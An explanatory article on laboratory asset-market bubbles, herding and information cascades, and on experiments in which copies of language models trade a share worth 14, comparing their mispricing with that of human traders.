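# Bubbles and herding when language model agents trade with each other

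## What bubbles, herding and cascades are, and how laboratories produce them

A bubble is a sustained rise in the price of an asset well above what the asset is worth, and it usually ends in a crash. Herding means setting aside one's own information to do what others are doing. Writers on finance use both words to explain episodes such as the Dutch tulip mania of the seventeenth century or the GameStop craze of 2021, but both are hard to prove outside a laboratory, because nobody can say for certain what the asset was worth or what each buyer privately knew. Economists have therefore built small markets with real money and a made-up asset, in which the experimenter sets what the asset pays and what each trader knows.

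Since 2025, researchers have been running market experiments with language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, in place of the students who used to take part. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) gives reasonable grounds for expecting opposite results. Software that works through instructions and calculations might trade more calmly than people do, while software that learned from human writing, including social media, might have picked up human excitability. Finding out which is right requires human results for comparison, and those date from decades before the models.

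### A market in which everyone knows the value

An asset's fundamental value is the sum of its expected future payments, discounted at the interest rate. If a share pays an average of 0.70 per period indefinitely and cash earns 5 percent per period, the share is worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, because 14 in cash would earn the same 0.70. If cash earns nothing and the share pays dividends for a fixed number of periods, its value is the sum of the expected remaining dividends.

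Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988) made the fixed-life case famous in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*. Later papers cite it as Smith, Suchanek and Williams, and call the design SSW. In the standard version, which Choo describes for students in *Asset Market Experiments*, a share lasts for 15 periods. At the end of each period it pays 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, an average of 24 cents, and after the last payment it is worthless. Its fundamental value is therefore 15 × 24 = 360 cents in the first period, 336 in the second, and so on down to 24 in the last.

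*Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Duffy and Ünver, 2003) describes how the laboratory markets worked. Nine or twelve traders started with different mixes of cash and shares of equal total value. In one version, where shares were initially worth $3.60, some traders held $2.25 and three shares and others held $9.45 and one share, each worth $13.05 in total. During each 240-second period, anyone could post a bid to buy or an offer to sell one share, or accept the best price on the screen. The experimenters calculated the fundamental value and displayed it every period.

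Standard theory predicts that any trades will take place near the fundamental value of 360, then 336, then 312, because everyone has the same information about the same asset. In experiments, prices usually start below the fundamental value, climb past it, stay high through the middle periods while the value keeps falling, and collapse near the end. Williams, Suchanek and Smith saw a bubble and crash in 14 of 22 experiments. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 such markets in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* and found that prices among first-time traders typically peaked at two to three times the fundamental value. The booms lasted 10 or 11 of the 15 periods, and each share changed hands five or six times on average.

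The obvious explanations for these bubbles have little support. Bubbles were about as large when the share paid exactly its expected dividend every period, so uncertainty about dividends is not the cause. Replacing students with business people, corporate executives and over-the-counter dealers did not help either; one of the most severe bubbles in the original series came from a group of small-business owners in Tucson. Allowing short sales (selling borrowed shares, which lets a sceptic bet that the price will fall) did not significantly shrink bubbles, and letting inexperienced traders buy with borrowed money made them larger.

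### What moves the price, and what experience does

A trader who knows that a share is worth 240 may still pay 300 for it if she expects to sell at 350. The experimenters looked for such hopes of resale in the order flow. They regressed the change in the mean price on "excess bids", the number of bids minus the number of offers in the period before:

Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ = α + β(Bₜ₋₁ − Oₜ₋₁)

Their results supported an α equal to minus the expected dividend, and a positive β. This means that when bids and offers balance, the price drops by 24 cents a period, the same amount as the fundamental value. When bids outnumber offers, the price falls by less than that, or rises. Traders were also asked to forecast the next period's mean price, with a prize for the best forecaster. On average, they missed every jump and turning point and caught up one period late. Porter and Smith report that the excess of bids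 over offers, by contrast, frequently predicted the turning points.

Excess bids are a useful but rather noisy sign of speculative demand, and it is less clear how reliable this equation is. Across the experiments in Porter and Smith's review, it explained from 4 to 63 percent of the variation in price changes. When they pooled all the markets, including those with altered rules, they could not reject the hypothesis that β is zero.

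Experience reduces bubbles more than any other treatment. Researchers measure a bubble's size by its amplitude, which is the trough-to-peak change in the gap between price and fundamental value, divided by the initial fundamental value. Porter and Smith report an average amplitude of 1.21 for 19 markets of first-time traders, 0.75 for four markets of people who had traded once before, and 0.10 for people who had traded twice before. The last average comes from only three markets. Williams and colleagues claimed only that experience makes a bubble less likely. A later experimental paper has a more pessimistic title, *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*.

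Reading about bubbles does less to prevent them than having traded through one. In another set of markets, three graduate students who had studied the 1988 paper, and who could see the bid and offer counts, traded alongside six or nine ordinary participants. When the other participants had traded once before and the graduate students could sell short, prices behaved roughly as theory predicts. When the others were new, their buying overwhelmed the graduate students, who by period 11 had sold all the shares they could, including borrowed ones. This matters for language models, whose training text very likely includes descriptions of this experiment, because a few well-read traders may not be enough to hold a price down.

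Duffy and Ünver filled the same market with artificial traders that do almost no thinking. Each one is a buyer or a seller at random, and the price it quotes is a weighted average of last period's mean price and a random number between zero and a multiple κ of the fundamental value. Its cash and shares limit what it can do, and its chance of being a buyer shrinks as the end approaches. These traders produce a boom and a crash much like those human traders produce. This result is partly built in, because Duffy and Ünver set κ above 2, which puts the average random number above the fundamental value. Even so, it shows that a hump-shaped price path is weak evidence about what goes on inside the traders, human or otherwise. Finding that out requires their orders, forecasts or stated reasons.

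### Putting a number on mispricing

The early experimenters never precisely defined a bubble. Duffy and Ünver describe their approach as "call-them-as-they-see-them", which is tolerable when one team is looking at its own charts but awkward when several teams compare human traders with fifteen kinds of software. Two measures recur below, where Pₜ is the price in period t, Vₜ is the fundamental value and T is the number of periods.

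The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of (Pₜ − Vₜ)². Squaring gives large gaps disproportionate weight and treats prices that are too low the same as prices that are too high.

Relative deviation (RD) measures overpricing as the average of Pₜ − Vₜ divided by the average fundamental value. Choo credits it to Stöckl, Huber and Kirchler, who wanted a measure that would not change when an experimenter changed only the currency units. Their companion measure, relative absolute deviation (RAD), uses the absolute value of each difference.

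For example, an asset worth 10 in each of four periods might trade at 10, 15, 20 and 7. The gaps are 0, 5, 10 and −3, so the MSE is (0 + 25 + 100 + 9) / 4 = 33.5. The average gap is 3, so RD is 0.3, which means the asset traded 30 percent too high on average. RAD is 0.45 because it counts the last gap as 3 instead of −3. If the asset's value and prices were all ten times higher, RD and RAD would be the same, but the MSE would be a hundred times larger. Comparing MSEs from different designs is therefore not very informative unless the asset values and units match.

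### Information cascades

Traders in the SSW market have no private information, whereas the theory of herding assumes that each person has a little and can watch what others do. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates herding with two neighbouring restaurants and 100 diners. Restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one diner with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner can infer the first one's tip, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51 percent odds and goes to A as well. She would have done so whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 eat at A, though their pooled tips make it practically certain that B is better.

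Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently arrived at the same idea and named it. A person is in an information cascade when her action does not depend on her private signal. Each person makes the best choice available to her, with no desire to conform, but in doing so she withholds her information from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this side effect the herd externality. To avoid it, people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

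A small example shows how often this goes wrong. Two options, A and B, are equally likely to be the right one. Each person gets a private signal that is right two times in three. People choose in turn, and everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a person follows her own signal. Banerjee makes the same assumption in his formal model to minimize herding.

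The first person follows her signal. The second person does the same, because his signal either agrees with the first choice or cancels it, in which case the tie rule applies. The first two choices therefore reveal two signals. Suppose both are A, and the third person's signal is B. He has two signals for A and one for B, so by Bayes' rule A is right with probability 2/3, and he chooses A. He would also have chosen A if his signal had been A. From then on, everyone chooses A whatever their signal, so their choices carry no information. If the first two choices had differed from each other, the signals would have cancelled and the third person would have been in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one option leads by two.

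Both members of a pair are right with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, both are wrong with probability (1/3)² = 1/9, and they split the rest of the time. Since a split only restarts the process, the chance that the eventual cascade is a wrong one is

(1/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 1/5.

A one-in-five chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is better than the one-in-three chance of error a person would face alone. But it is very poor for a crowd of a thousand, whose pooled signals would almost never give the wrong answer. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten people choose without starting one is (4/9)⁵, or under 2 percent.

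The tie rule affects how often the wrong cascade occurs. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an undecided person tosses a coin. The second person then sometimes copies the first against her own signal, so two matching choices are weaker evidence than before, but they still start a cascade. With the same signals, the wrong cascade now occurs 2/7 of the time, or about 29 percent. Anyone comparing a population of language models with a rational benchmark therefore has to check which tie rule the benchmark uses.

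Cascades are also easy to break. However many people have joined, the evidence for joining is still only the first two signals. If someone publicly announces one more signal, as accurate as the private ones but favoring the other side, the next person whose own signal agrees with it faces a tie. She follows her own signal, and choices become informative again. Prices can have a similar effect. In both 1992 models, an option costs the same however many people have taken it, whereas a market price that rises as people buy can remove the advantage of following them.

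### Four things that go by the name of herding

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of research on cascades by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls the 1992 idea a "cascade" rather than "herding" because economists use "herding" loosely. In their view, similar behaviour alone does not make a cascade, since people who could see each other's signals as well as choices would also end up acting alike, and they would be right. Hansen and Lee make further distinctions, and the differences matter a good deal when language models are in the market.

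Herding in the strict sense is ignoring one's own information to follow others. It can be sensible, as in the restaurant queue, or it can cost the follower money, and Hansen and Lee put the rush into GameStop in the second category. It can also keep a price too high or too low if the early traders were wrong. Herding in this sense cannot explain the SSW bubble, because the traders had no private information about the share to ignore.

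Trend extrapolation is forecasting that a recent price movement will continue. Traders can do this from prices alone, without considering what anyone else knows. Of the four, it leads most directly to a bubble, because a price rise makes traders expect another, so they buy and push the price up further. This account fits the late-adjusting forecasts and hopes of resale in the SSW markets well. It also fits the experiments of Cars Hommes and colleagues, in which a computer calculates the price directly from participants' forecasts.

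Correlated trading occurs when agents make similar trades at the same time because they share a model, a data source or a rule, even if they can't see each other. Whether a bubble forms depends on what they share, because correlation amplifies its effect. If a thousand agents all buy below fundamental value and sell above it, they will hold the price near that value, but if they all chase trends, they will drive the price up, with nobody selling into the boom.

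Collusion is deliberate coordination for profit, and none of the human bubbles described above requires it. Colluding traders could push a price up, but to profit as a group they would need outsiders to buy at the high price, because trades among themselves only move money within the group.

Researchers cannot use a price chart to distinguish bubbles, herding and cascades. To study herding, they have to give traders private signals so that they can see when a trader acts against one. To study bubbles, they have to set the fundamental value and, ideally, collect forecasts.

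### Turning a language model into a trader

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no trading account and no memory between calls. Researchers use ordinary software to add what it lacks, and the result is a language model agent. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) describes a good example.

The agent first receives written instructions, much like those a student would get, on how the market works and what the share pays, along with an instruction to maximise its own earnings. It does not learn who the other traders are. At the start of every round, the software sends it a structured update with past prices and trading volumes, its own past trades, and its current cash and shares. Before it may trade, the agent has to revise two private text files, one for its plans and one for its insights about the market and its own mistakes. The software feeds both files back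 in the next round, so they serve as the agent's memory. They also give researchers a running record of the agent's stated reasons, which human traders rarely provide.

The agent then returns its price forecasts and its orders, each with a price and a quantity, in a fixed format that a program can read. It cannot spend cash or sell shares that it does not have. The 1988 market traded continuously, but here the software collects everyone's orders and picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose agents bid for three shares at 15 and two at 13, while others offer two shares at 12 and two at 15. At 13, only two shares can trade, because only two are offered at 13 or less. At 15, three can trade, so the software sets the price of every trade at 15.

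The researcher must also decide whether all the traders run on the same language model, which makes a single-model market, or on two or more, which makes a mixed market. Copies of one model still trade with each other, because the software usually draws their text partly at random and their notes and holdings diverge over the rounds. But they share whatever habits the model has, so a single-model market tests correlated trading even if the researcher did not intend it to.

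## The Caltech experiment: twenty copies of one model trade a share worth 14

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the first single-model markets. Most of the researchers were at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and the group had already run the same bubble experiment with people. They tested six commercial models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), Grok-2 (xAI) and Mistral Large (Mistral). They ran three markets for each model, with twenty copies of the model trading in each, and compared the prices with those from nineteen human markets.

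People pushed the price to more than twice the share's value on average, while the models stayed much closer to it. This difference is large enough that most objections don't undermine it. The paper describes the models as generally "textbook-rational", but that description is harder to defend because it fits only two of the six.

### Why the share is worth 14 in every round

Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash, and trades for 30 rounds after three rounds of practice. At the end of each round, cash earns 5 percent interest and every share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.7. After round 30, the experimenters redeem each share for 14 units of cash. (One appendix puts the starting cash at 140, but the instructions for both people and models say 100.)

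The value is easiest to find by starting at the end. A share bought in round 30 brings in an average of 0.7 in dividends plus 14 at redemption, or 14.7 in total. Cash would grow to the same amount from 14.7 / 1.05 = 14, so the share is worth 14 in round 30. A buyer in round 29 gets a dividend of 0.7 and then owns a share worth 14, which leads to the same sum:

(0.7 + 14) / 1.05 = 14

The same calculation applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. The value stays constant only because the experimenters set the redemption payment equal to 0.7 / 0.05. With a redemption payment of 20, the share would be worth about 15.4 in round 1 and 19.7 in round 30.

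A trader might still pay more than 14 in the hope of reselling at a profit. At a price of P, holding a share for one round costs 0.05P in lost interest and brings in 0.7, so the price has to rise by

0.05P − 0.7 = 0.05 × (P − 14)

for the holder to break even. That is only 0.05 at a price of 15, but 0.85 at a price of 31. A bubble in this market therefore has to keep accelerating to reward the people who hold the share. Standard theory rules out even an accelerating bubble. Nobody should pay more than 14 in round 30, so nobody should pay more than 14 in round 29 in the hope of reselling, and so on back to the start.

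Luck with dividends cannot justify a very high price either. Even if all 30 dividends were high, which has a probability of about one in a billion, a share held from round 1 to redemption would be worth only 18.6. A shortage of money doesn't keep the price down, because the market as a whole starts with 25 units of cash per share and, with interest and dividends, has about 147 per share by the last round.

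### How the auction sets one price

The market is a call auction, like Ouyang and Sui's. The traders submit their orders without seeing anyone else's, and a program picks the single price at which the most shares can trade. For each price that appears in an order, the program counts the shares in all bids to buy at that price or higher, and the shares in all offers to sell at that price or lower. The smaller count is the number of shares that can trade at that price.

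Suppose traders bid for four shares at 16, three at 15 and five at 14, while others offer three shares at 13, three at 15 and six at 16.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares on offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Six shares trade at 15, and buyers who bid 16 also pay 15. Buyers want seven shares at that price, so a bid for one share goes unfilled.

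Prices are whole numbers, so the smallest possible error is one unit. Traders can only name prices within 20 percent of the last market price. This slows a bubble but still allows a large one, since the price can rise from 14 to 16, 19, 22, 26 and then 31 in five rounds. If no bid meets an offer, the program reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer as the market price, so the recorded price can rise even when nobody trades.

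### What people and models did

About 342 people took part in the human markets. Some were Caltech students and staff, and the rest came from Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. They watched a video of the instructions and had to answer at least one of five quiz questions correctly to get in.

The human participants' prices averaged 31.3 and reached 102 in the most extreme round. *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (Henning and Camerer, 2026) describes the typical human pattern as a price that accelerates to about three times fundamental value and crashes towards the end. Low stakes probably don't explain the bubbles, although bonuses averaged only about $10 on top of a $20 fee. In *Human and Artificial Agents in Social Decision-Making*, a doctoral dissertation that covers this experiment, Henning (2027) found that neither higher stakes nor earlier experience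 of the market eliminated bubbles.

The table below gives the results that Henning and colleagues report. The correlation column compares each model's price path with the average human path.

| Traders | MSE | Average price | Price range | Correlation with human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 14.65 | 13–20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 14.94 | 14–20 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 13.43 | 7–20 | −0.40 |
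| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 15.17 | 12–20 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 18.17 | 14–22 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 16.48 | 14–20 | 0.49 |
| People | 429.80 | 31.31 | 12–102 | |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14 throughout. With whole-number prices, a market would have an MSE of 0.54 if its price were one unit off in about half the rounds and exactly right in the others. GPT-4o's price was 15 for much of the time, slightly too high, but that mistake costs little. By the formula above, holding a share at 15 costs 0.05 units a round until the last round, when the final holder loses about one unit.

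Grok-2's prices looked the most like those of human traders, with a bubble followed by a crash, but they peaked at 22. Mistral Large had a smaller bubble, and its price fell below 14 in the final rounds.

In the GPT-3.5 markets, the price rose steadily and never came back down. A few human markets did the same. But trading among the GPT-3.5 agents almost stopped towards the end, while people usually trade more as redemption approaches. With so few trades, some of the late prices may have been midpoints between bids and offers that didn't result in a trade. If so, that part of the bubble was a drift in bids and offers, and hardly any agents paid the inflated prices.

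Gemini 1.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. Its agents sold the share down well below 14, to as low as 7, and bid it back up as redemption approached. Henning and colleagues call this a "reverse bubble" and suspect that the model did not fully understand the task. At a price of 7, a share pays an average dividend of 10 percent a round, twice what cash earns, and doubles in value by the end. An agent that understood the instructions and tried to maximise its earnings would have bought as many shares as it could. Measured by MSE, this behaviour looks fairly mild, partly because a price of 7 is only seven units too low, whereas a human price of 102 is 88 too high.

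### Two problems with the mispricing figures

The human MSE of 429.8 comes from averaging the nineteen price paths first and then comparing the average path with 14. This lets high prices in one market offset low prices in another. An MSE calculated over individual prices equals the square of the average gap plus the square of the standard deviation. The human prices had a standard deviation of 16.4, so their MSE on this basis is

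(31.31 − 14)² + 16.42² ≈ 569

The headline comparison therefore understates human mispricing, if anything.

The same check casts doubt on the figure for GPT-3.5. Its average price of 16.48 and standard deviation of 0.92 give an MSE of about 7, not the 26.4 in the paper. An MSE of 26.4 would require prices around 19, but three-quarters of the recorded GPT-3.5 prices were 17 or lower. Either one of these figures is wrong or they cover different rounds. Based on the recorded prices, Grok-2 had the worst mispricing of the six models, with an MSE of about 22. Even with these recalculated figures, no model's mispricing is close to the human level.

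### Forecasts that the orders did not follow

In every round, each trader also forecast the price for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds ahead. Each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price earned the agent 5 units of cash. An agent that never traded would finish with about 674 units on average, and perfect forecasts could earn it up to 515 more. Agents therefore had a substantial interest in a predictable price, though a single trader among twenty could do little to make it predictable. People could win forecast prizes too, so the prizes alone cannot explain why the models were calmer than people.

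The paper defines the forecast error as the actual price minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too high. For the current round, the average error was 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was −1.54 for GPT-3.5 and 1.67 for people according to the paper's tables, though the main text gives −2.41 and 1.54. People differed from the models more clearly in the spread of their errors than in the average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 for people and 0.41 for GPT-4o. For forecasts ten rounds ahead, the average human error was only −0.53, but individual errors ranged from −178 to 96.

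The agents' accurate forecasts are only weak evidence that they are better at forecasting, because a price that stays around 15 is easy to predict and each agent is predicting the behaviour of nineteen copies of itself.

Forecasts can be accurate on average and still ignore useful information, so Henning and colleagues also tested whether each agent's average error was zero, whether one round's error predicted the next, and whether the agent's forecasts predicted its errors, as they would if high forecasts tended to be too high. No model did best on all three tests. GPT-4o had the least bias for the current round, but most of its agents failed the third test. GPT-3.5 was biased at every horizon but did best on the second test. That test allows for a constant error, so an agent that is too high by a similar amount every round can pass it.

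GPT-3.5's forecasts for ten rounds ahead averaged 25.3, and some were as high as 55. With dividends and interest included, an agent that expected to sell at 25.3 in ten rounds should have been willing to pay about 21 now. The price averaged 16.5, although the 20 percent rule would have let agents bid up to 19. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over many rounds, but it suggests that the GPT-3.5 agents forecast a much bigger bubble than they were willing to trade on.

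Gemini's agents showed a similar mismatch in the other direction. Their ten-round forecasts averaged 14.55, close to the true value of 14, but their own selling pushed the price as low as 7.

The form that agents filled in may have influenced their forecasts. It showed an allowed range for each forecast, and in the human version the range for the ten-round forecast ran from zero to three times the current price. If the agents saw the same range, its midpoint at GPT-3.5's average price would have been about 25, almost exactly the average forecast. Whatever shaped the forecasts, a trader whose orders do not follow from them is not a textbook trader, even if the price is close to 14. Henning and colleagues set out to examine whether agents responded rationally to their own expectations, but they tested only the forecasts, not the orders.

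### Are the models "textbook-rational"?

Before looking at the results, Henning and colleagues set out three possibilities: a model might trade rationally, trade as people do, or trade erratically. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the rational group, Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 in the human group, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the erratic group. So by their classification, four of the six models did not trade rationally. But mispricing was small by human standards for all six, which the abstract's word "muted" describes better than its "textbook-rational".

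The human-like group is also rather loosely defined. It includes Mistral Large, whose price rose and then crashed, despite a negative correlation with the human price path. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of a bubble, so Grok-2 scores 0.56 with a bubble that peaked at 22.

Three markets per model is a small sample. The twenty traders in a market all respond to the same prices, so they are not twenty independent observations. If GPT-4o markets bubbled one time in four, all three runs would still be calm 42 percent of the time. Results can vary between runs, since one of the paper's three mixed markets produced a noticeable bubble and the other two did not.

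The design also makes the right answer unusually easy for a language model to find. The instructions repeatedly say that each share converts to 14 units of cash, and 14 is also the fundamental value in every round. An agent would therefore trade at 14 whether it worked out the value from dividends and interest or just copied the number from its instructions. A redemption payment of 20 would make it possible to tell these apart, because the fundamental value would then change every round and differ from the number in the instructions.

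The same market is harder for people. Luengo, Tucker and colleagues, who studied communication among human traders, rate a constant value with dividends and interest as "highly complex", more so than either a simple constant value or a declining one. A person who forgot about interest would value the share in round 1 at 14 plus 30 dividends of 0.7, or 35. This mistake may well have contributed to the high human prices, but it cannot fully explain them, because that value would fall steadily from 35, whereas human prices typically rose faster and faster before they crashed.

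People also traded under harder conditions. They had 20 seconds to enter their orders and 30 seconds to enter their forecasts, and they chose between lotteries after each round. The agents had neither time limits nor lotteries. They also received the full instructions and their notes every round, while people watched a video once and then had the redemption value on their screens. Part of the gap between people and models could therefore come from time pressure and distraction. The experiment cannot show how much, because no human group traded without them.

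A more basic difference is that the human markets had about eighteen different people, while each model market had twenty copies of one model with identical instructions. Henning and colleagues treat the lack of variety as a finding and measure it by the variance of the agents' portfolio values, which ranged from 22.8 for GPT-4o to 50.0 for Mistral Large. The standard deviations are therefore roughly 5 to 7 units, or about 1 percent of what an agent would end up with if it never traded.

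But portfolio values reveal little about strategies when the price is close to 14. At exactly 14, an agent that sells all its shares and an agent that spends all its cash on shares finish with the same wealth on average. The agents' similar results are therefore partly due to the price staying near 14, and do not prove that they traded alike. Copies of one model with the same instructions probably did trade alike, but a count of their orders would be better evidence.

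Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use language models to replace people or to pilot human experiments in this kind of study. This is their best-supported claim, because it requires only that the models fail to reproduce the human bubble, and all six failed by a wide margin. They also report that the pattern persisted under dividend shocks and when agents went through the market repeatedly.

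Henning and Camerer still describe the result as "textbook-rational", a phrase that appears in the abstract for *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics* (2026), an American Economic Association session that Camerer chaired in January 2026. They qualify this by noting that the agents traded without any prompting designed to steer them. They also acknowledge that several models showed tendencies similar to those of people, and they are now adjusting the instructions to make the agents trade more like humans. They regard the known flaws of AI participants as a "to-do list" for researchers. If different instructions can produce a human-sized bubble, then the calm prices of 2025 result from a particular combination of model and instructions, not from a fixed trait of language models.

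The models are also old, as all six date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would not necessarily price the share even better. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six, made the wildest forecasts, but Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse than GPT-4o, which came out in the same year. Researchers have since run the same market with fourteen models, and bubbles did appear.

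## The same market with fourteen models: bubbles appear and instructions change their size

Prices stayed calm in the Caltech experiment, but not across a wider set of models. In April 2026, Ouyang and Sui reported on nearly the same market, with the same starting cash and shares, dividends, interest, and redemption payment of 14, but with 20 periods instead of 30. They tested fourteen models, using twenty copies of one model at a time. Six models kept the price within about half a unit of 14. The price strayed much further with six others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the most accurate models in the Caltech experiment.

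The last column below is the square root of the MSE, which converts mispricing back into units of cash.

| Model | Maker | MSE | Typical gap from 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 113.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 49.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 27.6 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 27.3 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18.5 | 4.3 |
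| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Google | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cogito V2 Preview | Deep Cogito | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The average price across all markets rose above 14 in the early periods, peaked and then fell, and trading volume was highest around the peak. Human bubbles have the same shape but are larger. Even the MSE for Llama 3.1 70B is about a fifth of the human figure of 569, which was calculated from individual prices at Caltech. The comparison is rough because no people traded in the 20-period version and a shorter market gives a bubble less time to grow.

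A model's family is a poor guide to how it will trade. Llama 3.1 70B had the worst mispricing, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, had almost none. Google's models improved just as sharply between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 4 Maverick did worse than Llama 3.3. Ouyang and Sui suggest that changes in architecture and in instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) explain such gaps, but they did not test this.

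In the two markets with the lowest scores, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, the variance of portfolio values across agents was zero to two decimal places. All agents start with the same portfolio and dividends are random, so agents with different numbers of shares would soon have different amounts of wealth. Hardly any shares can therefore have changed hands, and most of the recorded prices were probably midpoints between bids and offers that did not meet. The agents weren't making a mistake, since identical traders who agree on a share's value have no reason to trade it. But these markets provide little evidence about whether the agents would hold the price at 14 if someone else started to push it up.

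### From individual forecasts to a bubble

To try to explain the bubbles, Ouyang and Sui pooled tens of thousands of decisions from all the models and looked for habits documented in human investors.

The most important is trend extrapolation. They regressed each agent's forecasts on the four most recent price changes. When the latest change was 10 percentage points higher, agents forecast a price 1.2 percent higher for the current period, 3.9 percent higher two periods ahead, 5.5 percent higher five periods ahead and 6.1 percent higher ten periods ahead. (With controls for the round and the individual market, the ten-period figure falls to 4.4.)

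Ouyang and Sui interpret the growth from 1.2 to 6.1 as evidence that agents extrapolate short trends into long ones. But each forecast covers the whole stretch from now until the target period, so it should grow with the horizon if agents expect any further rise. Between five and ten periods ahead, it grows by only 0.6. The agents seem to have expected the price to follow a trend for a few periods and then level off. Even that expectation is hard to justify when the price is already above 14 and everyone knows the share will pay 14 at the end.

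In most of the forecasts, older price changes mattered less than recent ones, a pattern the researchers compare with fading human memory. A simpler reason may be that agents saw only the last three prices, according to the published instructions. Three prices are enough to calculate two price changes, and agents could know about anything older only if they had written it in their notes.

At Caltech, GPT-3.5 forecast a much bigger bubble than it traded on. But Ouyang and Sui find a "remarkably tight" link between forecasts and trades. They contrast this with *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), in which Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues found that human investors' portfolios respond only weakly to their stated expectations. Ouyang and Sui's plausible explanation is that a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the forecast it has just written influences the order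 that follows.

The link between agents' forecasts and their trades is statistically clear but doesn't look especially strong. If the researchers measured returns as fractions, as the size of their estimates implies, an agent that expected a price 10 percent higher in the current period was only about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. A trader who fully acted on such a forecast would almost always buy. The forecasts also may not have come first. In the published answer form, agents describe their planned orders before they enter any forecasts, so an agent that had decided to buy might have chosen forecasts to match. No people traded in this market, so the contrast with human investors relies on two quite different measures of behaviour.

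Ouyang and Sui repeated the 1988 regression of price changes on excess bids, and again found that prices tend to rise after periods when bids exceed offers. An excess of ten bids is associated with a price rise of 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the controls. Excess bids alone explain 12 percent of the variation in price changes, towards the low end of the range that Porter and Smith found in human markets. The constant term in the simplest version of the regression is 0.03, close to the zero expected when fundamental value is constant.

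These results support the idea that trend extrapolation and rising prices reinforce each other. But copies of the same model don't all join in at the same time. Trading volume was higher in periods when agents' forecasts differed more, although disagreement alone explains only 3 percent of the variation in volume.

Ouyang and Sui also find the disposition effect, the human tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long. Their agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the last price was above the average price they had paid, or 2 to 3 points after adjusting for the agents' forecasts.

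This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agents never paid for their first four shares, so the researchers assigned those shares a purchase price of 14. Until an agent buys more, a share has gained value whenever the price is above 14, which is also when any sensible trader should sell. Adjusting for forecasts only partly solves this, because an agent could expect the price to keep rising for a while and still want to sell some shares to be safe. Even if agents do sell winners early, this works against a bubble because it adds offers while the price is rising.

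### What the agents wrote while prices were high

To look for motives more directly, Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the plans and insights in each agent's notes from 0 to 1 on twenty mechanisms taken from theories of bubbles. For knowing speculation (their label is "rational speculative bubble"), a text scores 1 if the agent explicitly expects to resell the share at a higher price, 0.5 if it hints at this and 0 otherwise. For momentum, a text scores 1 if the agent follows price trends and 0 if it watches fundamentals. For herding, it scores 1 if the agent openly follows the crowd or fears missing out.

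They then compared periods in which the price was above 14 with all other periods. In the agents' insights, knowing speculation was 0.213 higher when the price was above 14, momentum was 0.181 higher, and worry about when other traders would sell was 0.047 higher. Herding was 0.003 higher in the insights, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 higher in the plans. The researchers conclude that many agents knew the share was overpriced and bet that they could sell in time.

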